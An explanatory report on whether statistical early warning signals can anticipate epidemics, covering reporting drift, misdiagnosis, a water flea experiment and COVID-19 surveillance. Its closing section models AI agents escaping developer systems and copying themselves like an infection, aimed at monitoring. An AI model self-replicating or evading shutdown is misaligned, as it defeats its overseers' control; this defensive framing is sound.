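Brett and colleagues, including O'Dea and Drake, found that the mean was one of the statistics least affected by imperfect reporting. O'Dea and Drake later called it a poor indicator, but the two findings are compatible. If p is low but constant, every expected count shrinks by the same factor, so a rising series still rises. If p changes, the mean rises or falls with it.

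In the birth-death-immigration process, the average number of reports is proportional to p/(1 − R). Doubling p therefore raises the mean as much as halving the distance to the threshold at R = 1, for example by moving from R = 0.5 to 0.75 or from R = 0.8 to 0.9. Reporting can change this much, as it did when COVID-19 testing widened in Toronto in spring 2020. An agency can rely on the mean only if it has evidence that both reporting and arrivals have been steady.

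The share of tests that come back positive offers some evidence about reporting. In the simulations by Pitzer and colleagues, this share changed when testing criteria changed, which also biased estimates of R. It also changed when laboratories tested more people without the disease, which did not bias R. A change in the positive share is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that p has changed. A stable share doesn't prove that reporting is steady either, because the share stayed roughly constant when a change in the delay between infection and report made the estimates of R wrong.

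The share of cases that are imported provides another check. In the birth-death-immigration process, this share is 1 − R, and it does not depend on p if doctors are equally likely to report imported and local cases. In the United States, 26% of measles cases from 2001 to 2017 were imported, which implies an R of 0.74, slightly above the 0.69 implied by the number of chains. The check would have failed for COVID-19 in early 2020 because American laboratories at first tested only people who had traveled to certain countries or had contact with a confirmed case, as Pitzer and colleagues note.

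The second factorial moment is independent of p only if p is nearly constant within each window, and O'Dea and Drake warn that a rapid change would alter the estimates. If p doubles halfway through a 52-week window, the expected value at R = 0.5 rises from 1.43 to 1.58, which is above the threshold of 1.5. If p rises fivefold, the value is 2.06, higher than at R = 0.9 with steady reporting. The false signal disappears once the window contains only weeks after the change. Shorter windows would limit this problem, but they would make each estimate noisier and so require more parallel series.

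The second factorial moment and direct estimates of R can cope with slow drift in the reporting rate. The second factorial moment needs data from many places, and direct estimates of R work only if the analyst knows which cases came from outside. Without that information, the analyst would attribute imported cases to local transmission, and any steady case count would give an R of about 1. None of these methods copes well with an abrupt change in who gets tested, so an agency needs to record the dates of such changes.

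A related study also used slowing down to separate reporting from transmission. In the University of Georgia's *Scientists a step closer to predicting epidemics*, O'Dea calls the approach "still a long way from practical use" and says it first needs testing on real data.

### When another disease enters the count

All four drift scenarios assumed that every reported case was genuine. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals to Identify Epidemic* (Arnold and Ferrari, 2025) simulated measles reports that included misdiagnosed cases of other illnesses, but it tested the more common warning statistics and not the second factorial moment.

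The simulations modeled measles in a population of 500,000 with birth and death rates similar to Ghana's. For the first five years, 93% to 100% of newborns were vaccinated. In 100 emerging series, coverage then dropped to between 60% and 80%, so susceptible children accumulated until R reached 1. In 100 comparison series, coverage did not change. R remained below 1 in these series but could rise slowly, which made the comparison more demanding than one with no transmission.

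On average, other illnesses with fever and a rash were either as common as measles or seven times as common. In some simulations, these background cases arrived independently at a constant average rate. In others, they came mostly from a rubella-like infection that caused large outbreaks separated by quiet periods. Everybody with a rash took a test that detected between 80% and 100% of measles cases and correctly ruled out measles in the same share of people with other illnesses.

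Even a fairly accurate test produces many false cases if the other illness is common. With seven background cases for every measles case, a 90% accurate test gives seven false positives for every nine true ones. The table gives the average share of positive results that are false.

| Test accuracy | Background as common as measles | Background seven times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 7% |
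| 95% | 5% | 27% |
| 90% | 10% | 44% |
| 80% | 20% | 64% |

Arnold and Ferrari summed the positive results by month, calculated eight warning statistics over the most recent year, and measured their trends with Kendall's tau. The next table gives the distance of the AUC from 0.5, so zero means no better than guessing and 0.5 means perfect separation. The bottom row gives the best accuracy of an alarm based on any of the eight statistics. Accuracy here is the average of two shares: the emerging series that set off the alarm and the comparison series that did not.

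| Statistic | Perfect test | 90% test, steady background, seven times measles | 90% test, recurring outbreaks, equal to measles | 90% test, recurring outbreaks, seven times measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocovariance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
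| Best alarm accuracy | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

A steady background of false positives did almost no harm, even when it made up 44% of the positive results. It raises the whole series by a roughly constant amount and adds some counting noise, but it doesn't create a trend. Some statistics scored slightly better than with a perfect test. With only 100 series in each group, the AUC of a useless statistic would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 by chance, so most of these small gains are probably due to chance too.

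Large recurring outbreaks of the other disease removed nearly all the information from the statistics. Every statistic was within 0.05 of chance, about what you would expect if none had any predictive value. The average number of false cases was the same as with a steady background, so their timing caused the difference. A rubella outbreak raises the false count for months and then subsides, which creates the slow, correlated fluctuations that the statistics are supposed to detect in measles.

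With large recurring outbreaks and a 90% accurate test, the index of dispersion could not distinguish emerging measles from non-emerging measles, even though it rose fairly consistently in the emerging series, with an average tau of 0.47. The AUC was exactly at chance, so the index must have risen about as often when measles was not emerging. An agency that looked only at the trend in the emerging series would have mistakenly thought the warning was working.

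The alarms failed mostly by not going off. Arnold and Ferrari set each alarm to go off after a statistic had exceeded a certain percentile of its earlier values for a certain number of months in a row, and they chose the percentile and number of months that gave the highest accuracy. With large recurring outbreaks and a 90% accurate test, the best alarm based on the autocovariance rarely went off in either group. In such a setting, the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that no epidemic is approaching.

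The mean performed best in these conditions, with an accuracy of 0.60, and Arnold and Ferrari found that background illness affected it least as long as the test was more than 95% accurate. These results don't resolve the mean's problem with drift, because the test's accuracy and the share of people tested stayed constant during each series.

### Why a perfect test was not enough

The best accuracy with a perfect test was 0.72. An alarm would have this accuracy if, for example, it caught 72% of emerging diseases and wrongly went off for 28% of the others. If an agency monitored 100 diseases and five were emerging, it would get about four correct alarms and 27 false ones. The 0.72 may be slightly optimistic, because Arnold and Ferrari chose the alarm settings and measured the accuracy on the same 200 series.

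The main reason for this result is probably the short time available. The stated birth rate, vaccination coverage and initial immunity imply that R was already between about 0.7 and 0.85 when coverage dropped, and that it then reached 1 within about one to five years. That leaves roughly 12 to 57 monthly counts, compared with 240 in the 20-year simulations by Brett and colleagues. Those simulations also started at R = 0, so R changed much more. False cases cannot explain the result, because a perfect test produces none.

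### How this varies between countries

The value of an imperfect test depends on which diseases circulate locally. Arnold and Ferrari cite estimates that rubella is about nine times as common as measles in Guinea-Bissau and about equally common in Botswana, while measles is 20 times as common as rubella in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If rubella were the only source of false cases, about 50% of a 90% accurate test's positive results would be false in Guinea-Bissau, 10% in Botswana and less than 1% in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A cheap test could therefore be a good choice in the Democratic Republic of Congo, especially if the savings paid for more testing.

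Testing a larger share of patients sometimes made outbreak alarms worse in *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance of outbreak* (Arnold, Kong and colleagues, 2026), because it also found more false cases. The study used ordinary alarms, which go off when the average number of positive tests over seven days exceeds a fixed limit. These alarms detect outbreaks already under way, which is easier than early warning. When background illness was steady, alarms based on tests that were 85% or 90% accurate were right about 90% of the time, about as often as alarms based on a perfect test. When background illness came in recurring outbreaks and was at least four times as common as measles, the alarms' accuracy fell to 80% or less, compared with 93% with a perfect test.

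Arnold and colleagues suggest that countries could use rapid tests while background illness is low and switch to more accurate laboratory tests during a suspected rubella outbreak. This would suit an outbreak alarm whose limit changes with the test. But for warning statistics, the switch would add another change in reporting. With seven background cases for every measles case, replacing a 90% accurate test with a perfect one would cut positive results by 38%, even if the number of measles cases stayed the same. An agency would need to run both tests side by side for a while, or analyze the periods before and after the switch separately.

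## Controlled experiment: a laboratory epidemic with unheated controls

Published studies nearly always report that the warning signals worked. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, reviewed 37 studies, 16 of them based on real-world data, and 36 of the 37 had found significant signs of slowing down before a transition. But a real outbreak comes with no matching record in which R stayed low, so its data don't show how often the same signal appears when no epidemic follows. Choosing records because an outbreak followed adds a bias that Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare to a well-known error in criminal trials.

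A laboratory experiment can provide the missing comparison with populations that are not heading for an epidemic. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for warning signals in eight animal populations, four of which were heading for an epidemic. They describe this as the first experimental study of early warning signals of an epidemic.

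### Eight populations of water fleas

The data come from an earlier experiment reported in *Experimental evidence of warming-induced disease emergence and its prediction* (Kirk, Luijckx and colleagues, 2020). The experiment used water fleas (*Daphnia magna*), which are small freshwater crustaceans, and a gut parasite, *Ordospora colligata*. Infected gut cells burst and release spores into the water, where other fleas swallow them while feeding.

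Each population had 150 to 240 large fleas. Kirk and colleagues started the infection by adding three fleas from a stock in which about 46.5% carried the parasite. Every third day, they removed 12 large females, tested them, and replaced them with three fleas from the infected stock and nine from an uninfected one. On average, 1.4 infected fleas therefore arrived every three days, much like the imported cases in the birth-death-immigration process.

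Four control populations stayed at 10°C, which is too cold for the parasite to keep spreading. Kirk and colleagues warmed the other four by 0.5°C every 15 days, so that they reached 12°C on day 60 and 13.5°C on day 105. Their model of the parasite predicted that R would pass 1 at 12°C, and the warmed populations later had epidemics.

Jarvis-Cross and colleagues analyzed the first 60 days. They calculated each statistic in 15-day windows, each with only five samples, and measured its trend with Kendall's tau. They did not subtract a smoothed trend first, because doing so exaggerated some trends and reversed others.

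### Alarms in both groups

Tau can be high by chance, especially when successive windows share most of their samples. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues therefore compared each tau with the values expected if no epidemic were approaching. They estimated these values in four ways: from two random models fitted to the population's own counts, from a formula that allows for autocorrelation, and from resampled versions of the record. They counted a trend as strong if tau was at least as extreme as 95% of the chance values in all four tests.

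| Population | Tau of the mean | Tests passed | Tau of the variance | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 (control) | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 (control) | 0.74 | 3 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 4 (control) | 0.77 | 3 | 0.77 | 4 |
| 5 (warmed) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 6 (warmed) | 0.71 | 3 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 7 (warmed) | 0.83 | 4 | 0.79 | 4 |
| 8 (warmed) | 0.65 | 1 | 0.76 | 4 |

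The variance rose strongly in two warmed populations and one control. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues also report a rising mean in one warmed population and one control, although the mean in control 4 narrowly missed the standard in one test, at 94.5%. A looser rule that required passing only three tests would not have helped, because the variance would have given alarms in three warmed populations and two controls, and the mean in two of each.

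With so few populations, these results are weak evidence of how well the statistics separate the two groups. Among the 16 possible pairs of a warmed population and a control, the warmed population had the higher tau in 11 for the variance and 10 for the mean, which gives AUCs of 0.69 and 0.63. In an experiment this small, the AUC of a useless statistic would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.22. The warmed population would have needed the higher tau in at least 15 pairs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

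The false alarm rate is just as uncertain. One false alarm in four controls is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. Even a test with a 5% false alarm rate would give at least one false alarm among four controls 19% of the time.

### Samples with no infected animals

Many samples contained no infected fleas. Before day 60, no sample from controls 1 and 2 contained more than one infected flea, and no sample from controls 3 and 4 contained more than two. The highest number was three in warmed populations 5 and 6, and five in populations 7 and 8.

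Small samples of a rare infection tend to produce such low numbers. If three fleas in a population of 170 are infected, a random sample of 12 will include none of them 81% of the time, and about a third of five-sample windows will contain only zeros. With ten infected fleas, 48% of samples will still contain none.

Repeated zeros made four of the ten statistics impossible to calculate. If every sample in a window is zero, the variance is zero, and the autocorrelation, skewness and kurtosis all require dividing by the variance or a power of it. The decay time was calculated from the autocorrelation, so it was also unavailable.

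Because of the zeros, the variance also added little information beyond the mean. When most samples are zero, both statistics mainly reflect the number of nonzero samples. They had exactly the same tau in four of the eight populations.

Controls 3 and 4 show how a few animals can cause a false alarm. Neither control had an infected flea in its samples until after day 20. The number found then fluctuated between zero and one until day 60, which was enough to raise both the mean and the variance. Detected infections declined after day 60, but the analysis period had ended by then.

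Larger samples would have contained fewer zeros, but they would also have changed the epidemic. Removing 12 fleas from a population of 170 takes out an average of 7% of the infected animals every three days. Removing 60 would take out 35%, leaving infected fleas much less time to shed spores, which would lower R at every temperature.

### Imitating the sampling

Simulations avoid this problem because the number infected is known without removing anything extra. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues used Kirk and colleagues' model to simulate 1,000 warmed and 1,000 control populations. They analyzed the complete records, then kept only every third day, drew a random sample of 12 fleas from an assumed population of 170, and repeated the analysis. The table gives the AUCs for 15-day windows over the first 60 days.

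| Statistic | Complete records | 12 fleas every third day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.651 | 0.622 |
| Variance | 0.578 | 0.463 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.541 | 0.440 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.506 | 0.446 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.504 | 0.428 |

Sampling did little to weaken the mean as a warning signal, which agrees with Brett and colleagues' simulations of steady underreporting. The variance was a weak signal in the expected direction before sampling and an even weaker one in the opposite direction afterward. Its AUC of 0.463 after sampling means that its trend tended to be slightly lower in warmed populations than in controls, not necessarily that the variance fell in warmed populations.

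With 1,000 series in each group, chance would typically move an AUC by only about 0.013, so the reversal is probably real. Its cause is less clear. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues attribute it to coarse counts, but the random variation in a small sample grows as an infection becomes more common. The variance should therefore have followed the mean, which still rose more consistently in the warmed populations.

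Sparse sampling explains only part of the failure, because the complete records gave poor warnings too. Across all window lengths and analysis periods that Jarvis-Cross and colleagues tried, the AUC ranged from 0.651 to 0.686 for the mean and from 0.558 to 0.632 for the variance. The tau scores of warmed and control populations overlapped by about 80% for the mean and more than 90% for the variance. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an alarm that goes off in 5% of controls would detect 14% to 17% of epidemics using the mean and 8% to 12% using the variance.

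The autocorrelation had an AUC of 0.500 to 0.523 on complete records, which is close to chance. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues therefore lost very little when repeated zeros in the real experiment made this statistic impossible to calculate.

### Why complete records gave poor warnings

The control populations were not in a steady state. Each began with only one or two infected fleas and received 1.4 more every three days, while sampling removed 7% of those present. If no fleas died and none infected each other, the number infected would climb from about seven on day 15 to 15 on day 60, toward a plateau of 20. Deaths would lower the plateau and bring it sooner, while transmission would raise and delay it. Infections should therefore have become more common in the controls even though their R never changed. A rising mean would reflect this real increase, but it isn't evidence of an approaching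 threshold.

The simulations support this explanation. Leaving out the first 20 or 30 days, when arrivals drove most of the increase in every population, made the mean slightly better at separating the groups. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues could not do the same with the real data because too few samples remained.

The warming was also fast for this parasite, although Kirk and colleagues describe it as slow. The warmed populations spent their first 15 days at 10°C, like the controls, so R rose to the threshold in only 45 days. Spores stayed in the water for an average of 35 days before water changes removed them, so one round of transmission took longer than that. Fluctuations had no time to lengthen, as in the COVID-like simulations by Looker and colleagues.

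Kirk and colleagues predicted the critical temperature using a model of the disease instead of warning statistics. Their model has 13 parameters, six of which depend on temperature. They took these from earlier experiments on the same fleas and parasite, and nobody has such measurements for a new pathogen.

These results may not apply to diseases that pass directly between people. The spores survive for weeks, so new infections lag behind changes in the number of infected animals, and Jarvis-Cross and colleagues suggest that this could make such epidemics harder to predict. The populations were also much smaller than those health agencies monitor. An experiment with a directly transmitted disease, a long stable period and slower warming would be a fairer test of the theory.

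### Other experiments with a comparison group

A controlled experiment with the same species of water flea also found warning signals, but for extinction instead of disease. In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) gradually worsened conditions for some laboratory populations and kept them constant for others. Four statistics showed evidence of the approaching tipping point as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, beforehand. The populations in constant conditions did not show these patterns. Relative to how fast each system changes, this was far more warning time than the parasite experiment allowed.

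Drake and Griffen also found that the signals were less reliable without constant populations for comparison, because the deteriorating populations had not yet stabilized when the decline began. They recommend collecting baseline data first. The parasite experiment had no such baseline because the infection began only 15 days before the first rise in temperature.

Frequent measurements did not solve the problem in a recent study of honey bees. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes, far more often than the sampling of 12 fleas every third day.

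The variance had an AUC of 0.53 on the 20-minute data and 0.32 on daily averages. The mean temperature, which falls as a colony weakens, did slightly better, at 0.66 and 0.57. With five hives in each group, the AUC of an uninformative statistic would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.19, so none of these values is clearly different from chance. Temperature sometimes stayed stable while the number of bees fell, so it is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength. The temperature pattern also shifted in October in most hives of both groups, so a seasonal change could look like a warning in a healthy colony.

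Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies approaching collapse, taking measurements at intervals from 0.1 to 200 days. In one-year records, neither the variance nor the autocorrelation showed a lasting significant trend at any interval. In 10,000-day records, the trends became significant after about 1,600 days if measurements were less than 100 days apart, but mites can destroy a real colony within one or two years.

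## Surveillance records: measles, COVID-19 and other diseases

Surveillance records can show how much a warning statistic depends on the way an agency collects and groups its counts, but not how far the statistic is from its correct value, because nobody knows the true number of infections.

### The same cases in different totals

The 2018 paper by Brett and colleagues includes one example with real data, weekly measles reports from California before an outbreak. They calculated the variance of the reports over a two-year moving window, then added the same reports into two-week and four-week totals and repeated the calculation with the same window. Grouping the reports differently changed both the variance and its trend, as measured by Kendall's tau.

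Four-week totals have a higher variance than weekly counts because they are larger. The variance would be four times as high if successive weekly counts were unrelated, and 16 times as high if they were perfectly correlated. O'Dea and Drake's formulas give values in between. With one arrival a week, infections that last a week and 45% of cases reported, switching to four-week totals multiplies the variance by about six at R = 0.5 and by about 12 at R = 0.9.

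The change in tau is more troubling, because a steady rise in R should produce a positive tau however the counts are grouped, if the record is long enough. The two-year window held 103 weekly counts but only 25 four-week totals, so a few high totals probably strongly affected the result.

The record does not show which grouping gave the right trend. The 45% reporting probability is also a national estimate rather than a measurement of this series, and it rests partly on studies of a 1991 outbreak in New York City and of Los Angeles hospitals in 1986 and 1989. Reporting tends to improve during outbreaks, so 45% may be too high for the quiet years before an outbreak.

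Aggregation had less effect on the record of pertussis (whooping cough) in Vermont, which had the highest incidence of any US state between 1992 and 2007. When Southall and colleagues combined monthly reports into totals covering two months to five years in their 2021 review, the trend in the variance barely changed. The five-year totals are weak evidence because the record contained only three of them.

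Other choices affected the Vermont results far more. The variance rose strongly when the moving window covered between 15% and 55% of the record, and fell strongly when it covered more. The sign of tau also depended on the period used to calculate it. Because the variance increased from 1995 to 2003 and then declined, tau was weakly positive over the whole record and weakly negative over the last four years.

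In Mississippi, which had the lowest incidence of pertussis, the result depended on how Southall and colleagues removed the trend. Tau for the variance was at least 0.75 when they subtracted the average of all the mainland states, but about 0.25 when they subtracted Mississippi's own smoothed trend. They could not tell whether pertussis was emerging or disappearing there.

### COVID-19 in England

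England published unusually detailed COVID-19 data. Looker and colleagues analyzed daily PCR-confirmed cases from June 2020 to December 2021 in 315 local areas, with populations from about 40,000 in Rutland to 1.1 million in Birmingham. They replaced each daily count with the total for the past seven days, which removed the dip caused by reduced weekend testing. They then divided by the area's population, subtracted the average for the surrounding health service region, and calculated each statistic over seven days. They used the same alarm rule as in their simulations, which required unusual values on three consecutive days.

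Most of the statistics were of little use. The autocorrelation, skewness and kurtosis were too noisy, as statistics calculated from seven values tend to be. The index of dispersion and coefficient of variation rarely crossed the alarm threshold.

The variance did much better, giving an alarm before the Christmas 2020 peak in 271 of the 315 areas (86%). In most of the other 44, cases formed a flat peak or R hovered around 1. The first alarms came mainly in the South East and East of England, near where the Alpha variant probably originated, and the last came 74 days after the first.

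Looker and colleagues also measured how much local areas within each of the seven health service regions differed on a given day. This spatial variance triggered an alarm 23 days before the Christmas peak in the East of England but only four days before it in the Midlands.

Hospital data also provided warnings. Each region had three main peaks in cases, around November 2020, January 2021 and July 2021, for a total of 21. The spatial variance of cases gave an alarm before all 21, the variance of hospital admissions before 18, and the variance of the number of patients in hospital before 17. The number of patients in hospital is a real-world example of snapshot data, which should in theory give better warnings, but here it did no better than admissions.

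Hospital data are a useful check because they depend less on how many people in the community get tested. But Looker and colleagues point out that hospitals may be under pressure to reduce patient numbers, and that a full hospital cannot admit everyone who needs a bed.

These results show how often the alarms preceded a peak, but Looker and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate. Nearly every area had a peak around Christmas, and any alarm from November onwards could count as a success. An alarm required high variance on three consecutive days, but one unusual day could keep the variance high for most of two weeks, because each day's variance used 13 days of reports and shared 12 of them with the next day's.

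The alarms also did not indicate whether cases were about to rise or fall. Looker and colleagues ignored alarms before the end of October because these probably signaled the start of the wave, not its peak. A health agency watching in real time would have had to distinguish the two without knowing when the peak would come, and they call for opposite decisions about restrictions. No area or region seems to have had an alarm before R crossed 1 around March 2021.

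Growth in cases could have set off many of these alarms without any critical slowing down. If an area always has 20% more cases per person than its region, then when cases double everywhere, the gap between the two doubles and its variance quadruples. A local increase in testing would have a similar effect. The alarms are therefore not clear evidence that the theory works on real counts.

### Poor data or fast change

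A warning may fail on real data because the case counts are poor or because the disease changed too quickly. Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, tried to separate these explanations by discarding poor data first. They looked for places where COVID-19 returned between March and mid-September 2020 after a first wave. Ten remained after they rejected records with very few cases and those where more than 5% of tests were positive around the time R reached 1, which suggests too little testing.

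They then divided the ten into two groups by how fast R had risen and how closely the fluctuations followed a bell curve. The first group was Luxembourg, Austria, Singapore, South Korea, the Italian region of Veneto and the Australian state of Victoria. The second was Denmark, Israel, Japan and Nepal. The table gives each group's AUC as a range because they subtracted the trend in two ways.

| Statistic | Mostly slow change and regular fluctuations | Mostly fast change or irregular fluctuations |
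|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.67–0.71 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.52–0.53 | 0.28–0.50 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.36–0.40 | 0.04–0.10 |

In the second group, the variance usually fell as R approached 1. Proverbio and colleagues consider this decline a spurious signal and suggest that the variance was still falling after the first wave when the second began.

Severe undertesting probably does not explain the difference, since all ten places had passed the same check. But the grouping does not fully separate poor data from fast change, because irregular fluctuations can come from erratic reporting as well as from people's behavior. Victoria offers a partial test, since R rose slowly there but the fluctuations were irregular. Its variance rose clearly only about ten days after R passed 1. In Israel, where R rose quickly and the fluctuations were also irregular, the variance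 stayed flat until more than 20 days after that point.

Even under good conditions, the warnings were short. The longest was five days, in Luxembourg, which was testing more than 70,000 people a week in a population of about 600,000. The AUC values also overstate how well the signals work as early warning, because Proverbio and colleagues counted signals as correct even if they came up to five days after R had passed 1. Their comparison periods came from earlier in the same records rather than from places that had no second wave.

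They used the number of active cases, which for most places they had to estimate by subtracting deaths and recoveries from all confirmed cases. The estimate resembles snapshot data but depends on how cases, deaths and recoveries are reported. If an agency records recoveries late, the estimate includes people who are no longer infectious.

Waves that follow one another closely make early warning harder even when the case counts are good. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, report that Dablander and colleagues suggested infections need to settle down between waves before the signals can be persistent and early. Proverbio and colleagues similarly found that signals become obscured when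 R changes about as fast as the infection runs its course.

O'Brien and Clements tested the same idea on raw daily case counts from the United Kingdom and other countries, up to June 2021. They combined the standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness into one score and restarted the calculation after each wave. The combined score missed about 28% of waves, compared with 37% for the standard deviation and 53% for the autocorrelation alone.

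The statistics and combinations tested missed an average of 62% of first waves, 27% of second waves and 22% of third waves. In the United Kingdom, the combined score missed the first wave, gave a warning 48 days before the second, and gave one ten days too late for the third.

The warnings may have failed in first waves because R was already above 1 when the virus arrived, so theory does not predict any slowing down beforehand, or because testing effort was changing. In third waves, the combined score's warning came an average of five days after cases began to rise. O'Brien and Clements attribute this delay to the short gap between the second and third waves, which was only a week or two in countries such as Argentina and India. More complete reporting would not have lengthened that gap.

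An early warning in raw counts may also be wrong. The warning for Britain's second wave came on about July 29, 2020, only 22 days after O'Brien and Clements restarted the calculation. An increase in testing could push such a short series over the threshold, and they acknowledge that testing effort changes over time.

### Interrupted and late reports

When an agency stops counting a rare disease, as happened with mumps in the United States in 2002, it loses the baseline for measuring a later rise. Early warning does not return as soon as the agency resumes reporting the disease, because a 52-week window takes a year to fill and measuring a trend takes longer.

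Other records are unbroken but contain too few counts. The World Health Organization reports many neglected tropical diseases only once a year. Southall and colleagues note in their 2021 review that detailed local data on sleeping sickness began in 2000, so only about 20 annual counts existed by then. By contrast, with daily counts of plague in Madagascar, Brett and Rohani's combined statistic gave a warning 27 days after the first reported case and 30 days before the major outbreak.

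Late reports are a problem even when they all arrive eventually, because the most recent counts are always incomplete. Suppose a disease causes an average of 100 independent cases every day, and an agency has received half of today's reports, 80% of yesterday's and 95% of those from the day before. The expected variance of the last seven daily counts would be about 440 instead of 100, although nothing about the disease has changed. Over the last 52 days, the variance would be about 150. Short windows react faster to a real change, but they give more weight to the days with missing reports.

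Studies of old records usually avoid this problem by using counts that have had time to fill in. *Impact of Primary Health Care Data Quality on Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Florentino, Bertoldo Junior and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference it makes, using visits to public clinics for influenza-like illness in all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities from October 2023 to March 2024. Brazil collects these records mainly to manage clinics and allocate funding. It asks municipalities to update them at least once a month and allows corrections for another four months, but the outbreak system needs new data every week.

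The researchers ran the same outbreak detector on the data available each week and on the completed records. Only 65% of the alerts in the completed records had also appeared in real time in the same week. The detector looks for unusually high counts rather than critical slowing down, so this figure does not show how often late reports would change the variance or autocorrelation.

Alerts matched more often when municipalities filed their records more completely and promptly. Florentino and colleagues classed a municipality's data as suitable if it had records for each of the past eight weeks and had filed at least 80% of them within two weeks of the visit. In a typical week, 71% of municipalities met this standard. Among them, 80.4% of alerts matched, so about one in five was still missing or mistimed. The standard covers missing and late records but not false cases, because the researchers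 could not check the diagnoses.

An agency could run the same comparison on its own warning statistics by saving a copy of the data each week. Without these copies, it can test the statistics only on records more complete than those it had when it had to decide.

### What to monitor for West Nile virus

For some diseases, agencies can choose what to count. West Nile virus circulates between birds and mosquitoes, and people and horses can catch it but do not pass it on. An agency can trap mosquitoes, test live birds, collect dead ones, or rely on reports of illness in people and horses. Delecroix, ten Bosch and colleagues compared these options in *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks* (2025), using simulations rather than surveillance records. R rose from 0.7 to 1 over about eight years in the emerging series and stayed at 0.8 in the comparison series.

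With a single source of data, the variance had an average AUC of 0.86 and the autocorrelation 0.73. Long runs of zeros made the autocorrelation erratic, and in the water flea experiment they made it impossible to calculate. The variance of the number of infected people had the highest AUC, at 0.88.

Combining sources raised the maximum AUC to 0.94, for the average variance across mosquitoes and a bird species that carries the virus without symptoms. But averaged over all the statistics and combinations, AUC rose only from 0.79 to 0.81, and some combinations needed four times as much data as a single source.

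Delecroix and colleagues reduced the number of observations over the same period, and separately lowered the share of infections observed to 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Every method performed worse, but the combined statistics lost less performance than the individual ones. Sampling less often hurt the autocorrelation more than the variance, so an agency that can sample only infrequently would do better to use the variance.

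A species' importance in spreading the virus did not determine how useful it was for early warning. This suggests that an agency could monitor whichever species is easiest to sample. But the model assumed that the virus spills over into people and horses fairly often, so cases still appeared when reporting was poor. Where human cases are too rare for doctors to find any, human case counts cannot give a warning.

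Collecting several kinds of data is also difficult in practice, because health, veterinary and wildlife authorities would each have to supply part of the data and might change their methods at different times. The simulations kept the chance of observing an infection constant, so they do not show whether combining sources protects against such changes. They also left out seasons, which strongly affect mosquitoes.

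### Outbreaks chosen in hindsight

Most studies of real records start with an outbreak and look for signals before it, so the false alarm rate is unknown. For example, Southall and colleagues report that autocorrelation gave a warning 24 months before the malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya, and variance gave one six months before. They also note that nobody had tried the method on records without a resurgence.

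Gao, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early detection of disease outbreaks and non-outbreaks using incidence data* that comparison data on diseases that cause no outbreak are scarce or incomplete, because agencies tend to overlook these diseases or stop collecting data early. The team therefore trained its prediction programs on simulated epidemics.

Choosing a method after seeing its results also creates bias. Gao and colleagues trained 32 programs, all of which performed almost perfectly on simulated data, and selected the best by their performance on real COVID-19 and SARS records. Two had consistently high accuracy. Because the same records were used for selection and testing, the two programs would probably be less accurate on a new disease.

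*Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves* tested 1.38 million combinations of settings for signals from virus genomes in the United Kingdom. Of these, 40,720, or about 3%, warned of all seven waves in the period studied. If every combination had a 60% chance of warning of each wave, independently of the others, about 3% would warn of all seven by luck. Success on all seven is therefore weak evidence that a combination would warn of the eighth.

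The pertussis records are a fairer test because they include states where the disease did not return. According to Southall and colleagues, Brett and Rohani's combined statistic gave an alarm in every state where pertussis returned, but also in 30% to 50% of those where it did not. If the disease were returning in ten of 50 states, an agency would get ten correct alarms and 12 to 20 false ones. Sporadic outbreaks may explain some of the false alarms. Changes in testing or reporting could explain others, but checking this would require independent estimates of how many cases each state missed.

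## How incidents involving AI agents are reported and counted

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, filling in forms or logging in to other computers. If an agent could install a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy could do the same, agents could spread much as an infection does. R would be the average number of working copies that each agent makes before somebody shuts it down. If an agent ran for ten days on average and made a copy every 20 days, R would be 0.5, and each agent that escaped from a developer's systems would lead to an average of two agents in total, including itself. If R were above 1, the copies could keep multiplying without any further escapes.

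Anyone trying to prevent this would want to know whether R was rising while it was still below 1. The obvious data would be the number of copies found each week or month, the equivalent of case reports.

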